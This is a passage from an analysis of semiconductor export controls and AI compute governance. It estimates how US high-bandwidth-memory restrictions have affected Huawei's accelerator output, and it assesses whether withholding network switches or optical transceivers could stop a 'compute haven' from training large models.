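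The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a license for AI chips going to data centers that supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this new control doesn't cover loose HBM. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still applies worldwide. The requirement that applies to HBM buyers even when they are abroad predates the AI Diffusion Rule and isn't among the main changes the law firm lists, so it appears to remain in force.

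The 2024 rule includes a temporary general license that permits some shipments of HBM for manufacturing, as long as any AI chips made with it are for companies and countries outside the restricted groups. The bureau set the license to expire on December 31, 2026, to give supply chains time to adjust.

### What the control means for a compute haven

CSIS counts 24 countries in Group D:5. A buyer in any other country could import loose HBM without a US license, unless it belonged to a company from a Group D:5 country or was under some other US restriction. The 2024 rule confirms that this applies even in Groups D:1 and D:4, two other US lists of countries that raise security concerns.

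The US restricts exports of loose memory to fewer countries than exports of finished accelerators. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement excludes US-based companies in those five named countries. The 2024 rule had taken HBM out of the paragraph of the regulations that contains these requirements. A haven in one of these countries might therefore be able to buy the memory freely but not the accelerators. That would help it only if it could also get logic chips and had somewhere to package them with the memory.

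A coalition couldn't simply adopt the US country list, which is based on arms embargoes rather than membership in an AI agreement. The current rule mainly targets China, but in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China would lead the coalition together with the United States. The coalition could keep the density threshold, the headquarters test and the stack counts, and replace the list with its own.

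Even with the right list, the coalition would still have to block finished accelerators separately, because entry 3A090.c would not apply to any of the HBM inside the accelerators at the example 100 MW site. Lowering the density threshold would not change this.

The memory control affects states that make accelerators, so far mostly China. CSIS considers SMIC essentially the only company in China capable of making advanced AI chips. The control could also affect a haven elsewhere that turned to Huawei because NVIDIA refused to supply it. At eight stacks per accelerator, a chipmaker would make 125 fewer accelerators for every 1,000 stacks it was denied, unless it had a stockpile, bought from smugglers or a Chinese supplier, or used slower memory.

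The coalition would have to watch only three main sellers and a handful of chipmakers, and it wouldn't need to know in advance which country would become a haven. But the control can only reduce how many accelerators a chipmaker produces. It can't determine who gets them, so a chipmaker outside the coalition could fill the haven's order first and make its other customers wait.

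## Have the memory controls reduced anyone's output of AI chips?

The US memory controls have very likely reduced Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026, perhaps by a factor of four or five at the high end, but they have not come close to stopping production. This conclusion depends on estimates of how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei obtained and how many processors it could have paired with HBM if it had free access to it.

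### Three sellers and a shortage

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM, measured in wafers (the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips), according to AI Frontiers. SK hynix had 50% of the market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). The shares total 101% because of rounding.

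The three companies can't meet demand. SK hynix and Micron had sold their 2026 output of HBM before the year began. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Microsoft, Google and ByteDance were scrambling to secure memory (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A new production line takes at least 18 months to build, so Caixin Global (2025) expected no substantial new supply until 2027 or 2028.

This shortage makes the controls easier to enforce in one way. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, argue that the three sellers have less reason to risk breaking US rules when supply is this tight. But the shortage also makes smuggling more profitable. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year ago.

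Much of that increase would have happened without the controls, since memory prices rose everywhere. The difference between Chinese and foreign prices is a better sign of the controls' effect. Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times as much for grey-market HBM as buyers elsewhere do.

### Counting Huawei's memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its researchers think memory limits Huawei's production, so they estimated how many accelerators each of Huawei's memory sources could support.

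| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. For the 910C, Epoch AI started with a stockpile of 13 million stacks and assumed that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei had already made about 300,000 accelerators with four stacks each and 610,000 with eight, which would have used 7.6 million of its stacks if a fifth of finished packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then added 150,000, because HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make that many more in 2026.

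The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of this memory and that an accelerator is finished five months after work on the wafer starts. Most of the new capacity therefore comes too late to affect accelerator output in 2026. Epoch AI also included a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, at a tenth of CXMT's output.

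The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that have allegedly smuggled HBM, treated it as smuggling income, and converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario.

Shipment data partly support the total. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That would be a steep increase, but Huawei didn't plan to start selling the 950DT until the fourth quarter.

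### The gap with NVIDIA

Epoch AI compares the two companies by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of NVIDIA's H100. On this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators equal 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA's estimated 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6%. The comparison ignores software, and Huawei's is less mature, so the practical gap is probably wider.

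With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and that Huawei's share of that supply falls to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Huawei's output would be 3.2% of NVIDIA's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed.

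Epoch AI also estimates that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI considers this much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 per unit, it would cost roughly $300 billion to $440 billion if each unit holds 24 to 36 gigabytes.

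The shortage has already raised prices for Huawei's customers. According to Reuters, the quoted price of a 950DT card rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI puts the price of NVIDIA's B300 at roughly $40,000, and the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at low-precision arithmetic. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it couldn't keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

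### How Huawei kept producing

Chinese companies had plenty of time to stockpile. The US government signaled for nine months that controls were coming, and sellers then had almost another month between the announcement and the deadline. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), counts 13 million memory stacks delivered to China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in that final month.

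AI Frontiers gives the same total of 13 million stacks but divides it differently, into 7 million from the last month and 6 million from before, and attributes all of them to Samsung. SemiAnalysis counts 4.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied before the last month and 1.6 million that came from other companies or by other routes, which also add up to 6 million. AI Frontiers probably credited Samsung with some memory that Samsung didn't supply directly. Epoch AI gives "more than 10 million" stacks in one place and 13 million in another, both consistent with that total.

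Deliveries in the final month alone were 3.5 times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in all of 2026. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Most of it was HBM2E, which doesn't suit the 950DT, so Huawei could use that memory only in older designs.

Smuggling has continued since the deadline. The rule exempts memory packaged with a processor, so smugglers have attached HBM to cheap, weak processors and recovered it in China. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that one such scheme had stopped after they exposed it, but warned that there could be others. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies were still getting HBM through third countries.

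According to The Information's reporting in Stan's article, Huawei had told some customers by November that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the rules. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and couldn't establish how much memory was getting past the controls. If Huawei does plan to rely on smuggled memory for its flagship, Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 accelerators may be too low.

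Huawei also designed around the shortage. Half of the accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, which move data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a proprietary type of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this, because in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Slow memory hurts some AI work less than other work. To answer a question, a model first processes the whole question at once ("prefill"), which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. It then produces the answer piece by piece ("decode"), which requires reading its parameters from memory again and again. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is designed for decode and training. Slower memory is therefore a limited substitute for HBM, and Huawei's published plans through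 2029 don't repeat the substitution.

Finally, China's memory makers bought equipment before they lost access to it. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. CXMT could also keep buying some tools because the United States left it off the Entity List after extensive lobbying by Japan on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. If CXMT had been listed, US companies would have needed special licenses to supply it.

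### A forecast that was right about memory

In the same September 2025 report, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and fewer in 2026. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Huawei shipped about twice that many accelerators in the first six months of 2026. But the prediction about Chinese memory has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM supports only 240,000 accelerators this year, and those use four stacks each, compared with eight in the 910C.

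The other 1.26 million accelerators use memory that SemiAnalysis had left out. The firm assumed no smuggling, expected the stockpile to run out sooner, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. A coalition that estimated a haven's output from its legal supply of one part could make the same mistake.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's computing output is growing more slowly than its chip shipments, because a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100 and the newer 950 only about 0.5 times.

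### CXMT in late 2026

The Information reported on August 31, in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, that CXMT had started making HBM3E in small quantities. CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, and the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory, according to Yim's summary for Reuters.

Two months later, sources told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of usable ones. According to Popa, one source expected limited production to begin by the end of December, and another said the memory performed more like the older HBM3.

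*The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware feature (Downing, 2026), found in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. This is consistent with the earlier reports, which describe samples and small runs, but it casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will support 240,000 accelerators in 2026, which would need 960,000 working stacks. Huawei may make fewer 950DTs than that, or it may get more of their memory from abroad. Huawei doesn't reveal who makes the memory. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to deploy at least 160,000 950DTs at one data center (TrendForce, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs*, 2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of total 950DT production this year, including chips with smuggled memory.

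HBM is difficult to make because losses in stacking the dies come on top of losses in making them. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks built from working dies survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Dies can crack or warp during stacking, and these problems worsen as stacks get taller.

Export controls are only part of the reason CXMT makes so little HBM. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, points to restrictions on imported equipment. But CXMT also earns more from ordinary memory, which gives it over three times as much storage capacity per wafer. Wang and colleagues expect the company to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and to use only about 30,000 of that for HBM. Digital Today relays a plan for 60,000. Under government pressure,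 CXMT could switch more of its factories to HBM even at a loss, and Wang and colleagues expect some of this to happen.

### Memory or logic?

The United States also restricts China's access to advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and to foreign factories that make advanced logic dies. These limits would hold Huawei back even if it had unlimited HBM. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC does for NVIDIA's newest accelerator, according to Epoch AI.

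Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for every logic die. At 0.8 H100s each, that would equal about 4 million H100s, which is 4.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output but only 17% of NVIDIA's output. By these estimates, a lack of HBM accounts for a factor of 4.5 in the gap between the companies, and weaker or fewer logic chips account for the remaining factor of nearly six.

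The memory controls probably caused less than the full 4.5-fold reduction. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million HBM stacks, nearly as many as the 47 million or so that NVIDIA's 5.9 million accelerators need at eight each. Huawei could use older and smaller stacks, but it would have struggled to buy 40 million in a worldwide shortage even if the sales had been legal. SMIC might not have delivered enough logic dies either. Huawei made the 950's dies 40% smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that too many of the large ones came out defective.

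Still, the Chinese government seems to have considered memory the tightest limit in 2025. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls, but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

The shortage of memory will probably account for less of Huawei's disadvantage over time. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, NVIDIA would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. For 2028, Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage to fall to 11-fold in memory and grow to 9-fold in computing power per gigabyte. Restrictions on logic chips would then hold Huawei back almost as much as the shortage of memory. The two constraints also overlap, because lithography limits make it harder for CXMT to produce good memory dies.

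### A state with no memory industry

A smaller compute haven couldn't copy CXMT in time to matter. CXMT started in 2016 and after ten years still can't make HBM reliably. It built on technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker whose patents it licensed in 2019, and hired engineers from Qimonda, US companies and South Korea. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of the first phase. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) by 2025, when it made its first annual profit.

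A haven starting from nothing would also need three separate capabilities. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists these as making the memory dies, making the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and packaging the dies together, each with its own bottlenecks. Even with all three, the haven would have no logic chips to attach the memory to.

But a haven needs far less memory than Huawei. The example 100 MW site contains about 295,000 stacks, so the 7 million that Samsung shipped in one month would supply more than 23 such sites. Even the 80,000 accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to memory smuggled in 2026 contain 320,000 stacks. A leak too small to help Huawei catch up with NVIDIA could be enough for one haven, if a chipmaker built the memory into accelerators for it.

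The haven would more likely buy finished accelerators, and Huawei could spare some despite its shortage. One percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output is 15,000 accelerators, equivalent on paper to 8,800 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits a training run to the amount of computation 16 H100s could do in two years. At the same efficiency, 8,800 H100s would reach that limit in about 32 hours.

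## Could withholding network switches keep a haven from building a large cluster?

Withholding the best network switches would make a haven's cluster slower or more expensive, but it probably wouldn't prevent one. Older switches can join just as many accelerators, and Huawei builds large clusters around its own networking technology.

### What switches do during training

A training cluster usually holds many copies of the model, each on its own group of accelerators, and each copy learns from different examples. After every step, the groups combine their results over the scale-out network so that all the copies stay identical. No group can move on until this exchange finishes, so one congested link can delay the whole cluster.

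Some work, such as splitting a single calculation among several accelerators, requires even closer communication. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that builders often confine this traffic to one computer because ordinary scale-out networks handle it badly.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the results of one step take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the 72 accelerators in a rack share one copy of the model, each handles about 28 gigabytes. The usual method of combining results has each accelerator send roughly twice that, or 56 gigabytes. Sending that much takes 0.56 seconds through a port running at 800 gigabits per second, the speed in the example 100 MW site, and 4.4 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Software can shorten the wait by sending some results while the accelerators are still calculating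 others.

Most clusters use either InfiniBand or Ethernet for the scale-out network. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and NVIDIA is practically its only supplier. An InfiniBand device sends data only when the next device has room for it, so switches don't discard packets in heavy traffic. Ethernet is the standard in ordinary offices and data centers, and many companies make it. A traditional Ethernet switch discards packets when it runs out of room, and resending them can stall a training job.

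Newer Ethernet switches manage congestion much better than older ones. An Ethernet extension called RoCE lets one machine write directly into another's memory, as InfiniBand does. Huawei uses RoCE to connect its largest systems to each other. IEEE ComSoc (2026) describes Ethernet as gaining on InfiniBand in data centers. A coalition that withheld only InfiniBand would achieve little, since the haven could use Ethernet.

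### Who makes the switch chips

Few companies design the chips inside the fastest Ethernet switches. Cisco announced its G300 in February 2026, and IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) presents it as a rival to Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Both chips can forward 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second.

The Machine Behind AI, an online book, estimates that Broadcom has 70–90% of the market for chips in cloud companies' Ethernet switches. NVIDIA is the main challenger, and Marvell and Cisco also compete.

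The top of that range looks too high for 2026. IDC (2026) found that NVIDIA, which uses its own chips, earned 21.5% of all revenue from finished data center Ethernet switches in the first quarter, more than any other company. Its sales of these switches had almost tripled in a year, to $2.1 billion. But shares of switch revenue may not match shares of the chip market, because most switch makers buy their chips from other companies.

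Rankings for AI clusters alone are different again. In second-quarter figures from the research firm Dell'Oro, published by DRI, the manufacturer Celestica was narrowly ahead of NVIDIA, with Arista third and Cisco fourth. Celestica and Arista mostly use Broadcom's chips, so a coalition that wanted to stop their sales could go to Broadcom instead of to every company that assembles switches.

Broadcom, NVIDIA, Marvell and Cisco are all US companies, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced switch chips. The main alternatives are Chinese. LP Information's *Global Data Center Ethernet Switch Chips Market Growth 2026-2032* lists China's Centec among the main makers of data center switch chips, but that is weak evidence that its chips would suit a large training cluster. The evidence for Huawei is much stronger, because it has already built a demanding network for its own accelerators.

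### Replacing new switches with old ones

The number of ports on a switch largely determines how many switches a cluster needs. Suppose every switch has k ports and the builder wants full bandwidth, so that all the accelerators can send data at top speed at once. Each leaf switch connects half its ports to accelerators and half to spine switches. Each spine switch has one link to every leaf, which limits the network to k leaves with k/2 accelerators each.

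Two layers: up to k²/2 accelerators, using 3k/2 switches

Three layers: up to k³/4 accelerators, using 5k²/4 switches

A builder with 128-port switches can join 8,192 accelerators in two layers, using 192 switches. Two layers of 32-port switches can join only 512 accelerators, so reaching 8,192 takes three layers and 1,280 switches.

The extra layer increases the number of switches needed because each link between two switches uses a port on both. Each accelerator uses three switch ports in a two-layer network, five in a three-layer network and seven in a four-layer network. Multiplying this figure by the number of accelerators and dividing by k gives the number of switches. The table shows the results for 8,192 accelerators and for the 36,864 in the example 100 MW site.

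| Ports per switch | Switches for 8,192 accelerators | Switches for 36,864 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 192 (two layers) | about 1,440 (three layers) |
| 64 | 640 (three layers) | about 2,880 (three layers) |
| 32 | 1,280 (three layers) | about 8,060 (four layers) |

Real designs can need more. Cisco's parts list implies 4,160 switches between the accelerators at the example site.

Running even 8,060 switches would be feasible. If each drew a kilowatt, they would use about 8 MW of the site's 100 MW. They would also need more cables, more optical modules and more people to replace failed parts.

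The haven might not need more switches. A switch chip can divide its capacity among a few fast ports or many slow ones. A chip that forwards 12.8 terabits per second, an eighth as much as the newest ones, can serve 128 ports if each runs at 100 gigabits per second. Broadcom was selling such chips in the late 2010s. With them, the haven could join 8,192 accelerators using the same 192 switches, but each accelerator would have an eighth of the bandwidth.

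Recovering the lost speed is harder. The haven could give each accelerator eight slow ports instead of one fast one and build eight identical networks side by side. For 8,192 accelerators, that would take 1,536 switches with 128 ports each, or 10,240 old 32-port switches running at 100 gigabits per second, which is more than one switch per accelerator.

### How much slower ports would delay training

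Cisco says its G300 improves job completion time by 28%, according to IEEE ComSoc. A better switch can save only the time that accelerators spend waiting for the network. If Cisco means that jobs take 28% less time, accelerators on the network it used for comparison must have spent at least 28% of their time waiting. The figure comes from the seller, and accelerators in other clusters may spend much less time waiting.

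Taking 28% as the share of time spent waiting, and assuming that this share grows in proportion as ports get slower:

training time = 0.72 + 0.28 × (old port speed ÷ new port speed)

Training would take 1.28 times as long with ports at half speed, and almost three times as long with ports at an eighth of the speed.

The trillion-parameter example gives a smaller delay. If one step takes ten seconds of calculation and no data is exchanged during that time, switching from 800 to 100 gigabits per second lengthens the step by 37%, from 10.6 to 14.4 seconds. The delay would be longer if the model exchanged more data or if slow ports also caused congestion.

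Neither delay would do much to enforce the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The example site could reach the agreement's limit on a training run in under eight hours, so it would pass the limit in less than a day even if slow ports tripled that time. The same slowdown would matter more for a run that would take a year on a fast network.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has used networking to make up for weaker accelerators. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks in one scale-up network. Epoch AI says large systems and networking are arguably where Huawei is most competitive with NVIDIA.

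The network has two layers. According to Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, the accelerators sit in 48 computers, each with eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Each of a computer's seven switch chips connects to a different group of 16 second-layer chips, and every second-layer chip has 48 ports, one for each computer. The system therefore contains 448 switch chips (48 × 7 + 7 × 16), more than one per accelerator. Four of the 16 racks hold only networking equipment.

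In return, Huawei gets a network that is almost as fast between computers as inside one. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between computers is less than 3% lower and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

The large scale-up group lets Huawei match, on paper, an NVIDIA rack with much stronger accelerators. Each of Huawei's 384 accelerators equals about 0.8 H100s, so the group equals roughly 307 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, equals about 243. Huawei's group uses more than five times as many accelerators, and each has a slower link to the rest of the group, at 0.4 terabytes per second compared with 0.9.

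The system performs well at answering questions. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per accelerator while running DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on NVIDIA H800s. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Huawei's comes from a test and DeepSeek's from a live service, but they suggest that the network helped Huawei get high throughput from its accelerators.

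The evidence on training is worse for Huawei. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend accelerators but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, so it went back to NVIDIA. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how immature Huawei's software is. A haven that bought Huawei systems might have the same trouble, even with good switches.

Huawei also faces limits as its systems grow. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 accelerators, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says Huawei can't give every pair of accelerators full bandwidth at that size, so it arranges them in a hierarchy of 64 per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods. Nearby accelerators can exchange data quickly, but traffic between distant ones shares links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows real work.

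### How US export rules treat switches

US rules restrict AI accelerators much more tightly than the switches that connect them. The Export Administration Regulations put computers in Category 4 and telecommunications and encryption products in Category 5. When the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, exporters asked how to treat a switch component powerful enough to meet the new thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment and would not put a router or switch in Category 4.

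High-end switches therefore generally belong in Category 5. Entry 5A002 covers many that encrypt data, and 5A992 covers mass-market encryption products. Other switches usually fall under 5A991, which covers telecommunications equipment outside the stricter 5A001. Sellers can ship goods under 5A991 and 5A992 to most countries without a license, and License Exception ENC, for encryption products, covers many sales under 5A002.

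The same 2023 rule added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries, including 5A002 and 5A992. These paragraphs cover products in each entry that also reach the performance thresholds for AI chips or computers. They were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations. But the thresholds measure arithmetic performance, and a switch mostly forwards data, so an ordinary switch wouldn't meet them however fast its ports were. A coalition that wanted to restrict switches would need a new threshold or one of governments' general powers over uncontrolled goods.

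The United States once used the speed of a chip's connections to decide which AI chips to restrict. Under the October 2022 rule, entry 3A090 covered chips that met a threshold for arithmetic speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary memory (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). NVIDIA then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections than the A100 and H100 but the same speed at AI arithmetic.

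The bureau dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, effective that November. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), lists the removal of "interconnect bandwidth". The new test covered data center chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was also high enough. Officials said the new threshold for performance per unit of area would catch the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the connection-speed test, but this was probably a mistake, because the revised entry doesn't contain it.

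The 2023 rule kept a lower threshold for connection speed in a much less restrictive entry, 3A991.p. The bureau had added chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second to that entry in 2022, according to Berkeley Lab's guidance for exporters. A switch chip sold on its own with the G300's capacity moves 12,800 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it seems to fall under this entry. But sellers can send goods under 3A991 to most countries without a license.

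The bureau changed the test because it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". If those chips included the H800, slowing its connections had not slowed training much. This is only indirect evidence about withholding scale-out switches, because even the H800's reduced links were several times faster than a typical scale-out port.

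### Could a coalition refuse the sale?

The best argument for using switches as an enforcement tool is that their supply is concentrated. The four leading US designers could refuse an order from a haven, and the coalition could ask TSMC to stop making chips for anyone who supplied a haven. Refusing would also cost the designers little for now, because supply is limiting sales, and Dell'Oro expects that to continue for at least another one or two years.

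A coalition would also have a fair chance of noticing a large order. IDC's figures imply that companies spent about $9.8 billion on data center Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, the example site's roughly 4,750 switches would cost about $240 million, or more than 2% of that quarter's sales. A single order of that size from an unfamiliar buyer would attract attention, but fifty orders of 95 switches from companies in different countries might not.

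Ordinary data centers use the same products, so a haven would have many plausible reasons to buy them. Its phone company or largest bank could order modern switches, ostensibly for its own use, and pass them on. Cloud companies also replace their switches every few years, and brokers resell the old ones. A coalition would have to track equipment that nobody had reason to track when it was new, including switches already in service before the agreement.

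A coalition could restrict switches above a certain capacity, but the haven could still build its cluster from older switches below the limit. A limit low enough to cover those switches would mean requiring licences for equipment that hospitals, universities and internet providers routinely buy.

Whether China joins the coalition matters more than the exact threshold. If it joined, as Scher and colleagues propose, the members would control almost all production of suitable switches, and a haven would have to rely on old, diverted or smuggled ones. If China stayed out, Huawei could sell the haven both accelerators and the network equipment to connect them.

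With a perfect embargo on scale-out switches, the haven could still run computations within a single scale-up group, because the switches inside it come with the accelerators. Even if the accelerators in one GB300 rack were only as fast as H100s, they would reach the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 162 days. A CloudMatrix 384 would reach it in about 38 days, if the haven could get the software to work.

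## Who controls the supply of optical transceivers?

No single country controls the supply of optical transceivers. Chinese companies assemble most of them, but they buy the most important chips and many of the lasers from American and Japanese firms. The laser makers need indium phosphide, which China exports only under license. A coalition that included both the United States and China could cut off a haven from nearly all new transceivers. If either country stayed out, the haven could probably get enough of them.

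### Inside a module

A module that carries 800 gigabits per second usually handles the data as eight parallel streams of 100 gigabits per second each. When the module sends data, a digital signal processor (DSP) corrects distortion in the electrical signal from the switch and encodes the data. A laser supplies the light, and a modulator varies its brightness among four levels, so each pulse carries two bits. In the receiving module, a photodetector turns the light back into electric current, and a DSP recovers the original bits.

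Manufacturers combine the laser and modulator in two main ways. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has both on one chip. In the other design, a continuous-wave laser shines steadily into a separate silicon chip that contains the modulators, and one laser can supply light for several data streams.

Whoever assembles the parts must align them with nanometer precision, remove the heat from a very small box, and do both with few rejects, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). It compares Zhongji Innolight, the Chinese market leader, to Foxconn, which assembles much of the world's consumer electronics. A haven that bought all the parts would still need this skill, and even established Western makers would take more than a year to expand.

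Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink buy their fastest DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, which Counterpoint Research calls a US duopoly. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. China is catching up faster in lasers than in DSPs. According to TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), Chinese firms had 16% of the world's capacity to make EMLs and continuous-wave lasers in 2025 and should have 28% by 2028. Caixin Global reports that Beijing wants domestic firms to supply 45% of high-end EMLs by 2028, but that these firms lag far behind in advanced DSPs.

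Most of these lasers start as wafers of indium phosphide, a material that China has required licenses to export since February 2025. KrASIA's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*, a republished Nikkei Asia article, reported that demand had made the wafers scarce and that Chinese controls on indium and other raw materials had worsened the shortage. Japan's Sumitomo Electric also makes the wafers, so China isn't the only source. A complete cutoff of Chinese exports would also leave Chinese module makers short of the lasers they import.

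### How large is China's share?

Estimates of China's share range from 56% to about two thirds, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Companies | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | All Chinese makers | 56% | TrendForce |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group | 46% | TrendForce |
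| Modules supplied | All Chinese makers | nearly two thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data center modules | All Chinese makers | about 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Market for modules of 800 gigabits and above | Innolight and Eoptolink | more than 60% | LightCounting, via Caixin Global |

Counterpoint Research puts Innolight's share of transceiver revenue across all speeds at 27% and ranks Eoptolink third, behind Coherent at 17%. Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, therefore have less than 44% of the whole market, but they have well over half of the market for the modules that new AI clusters use.

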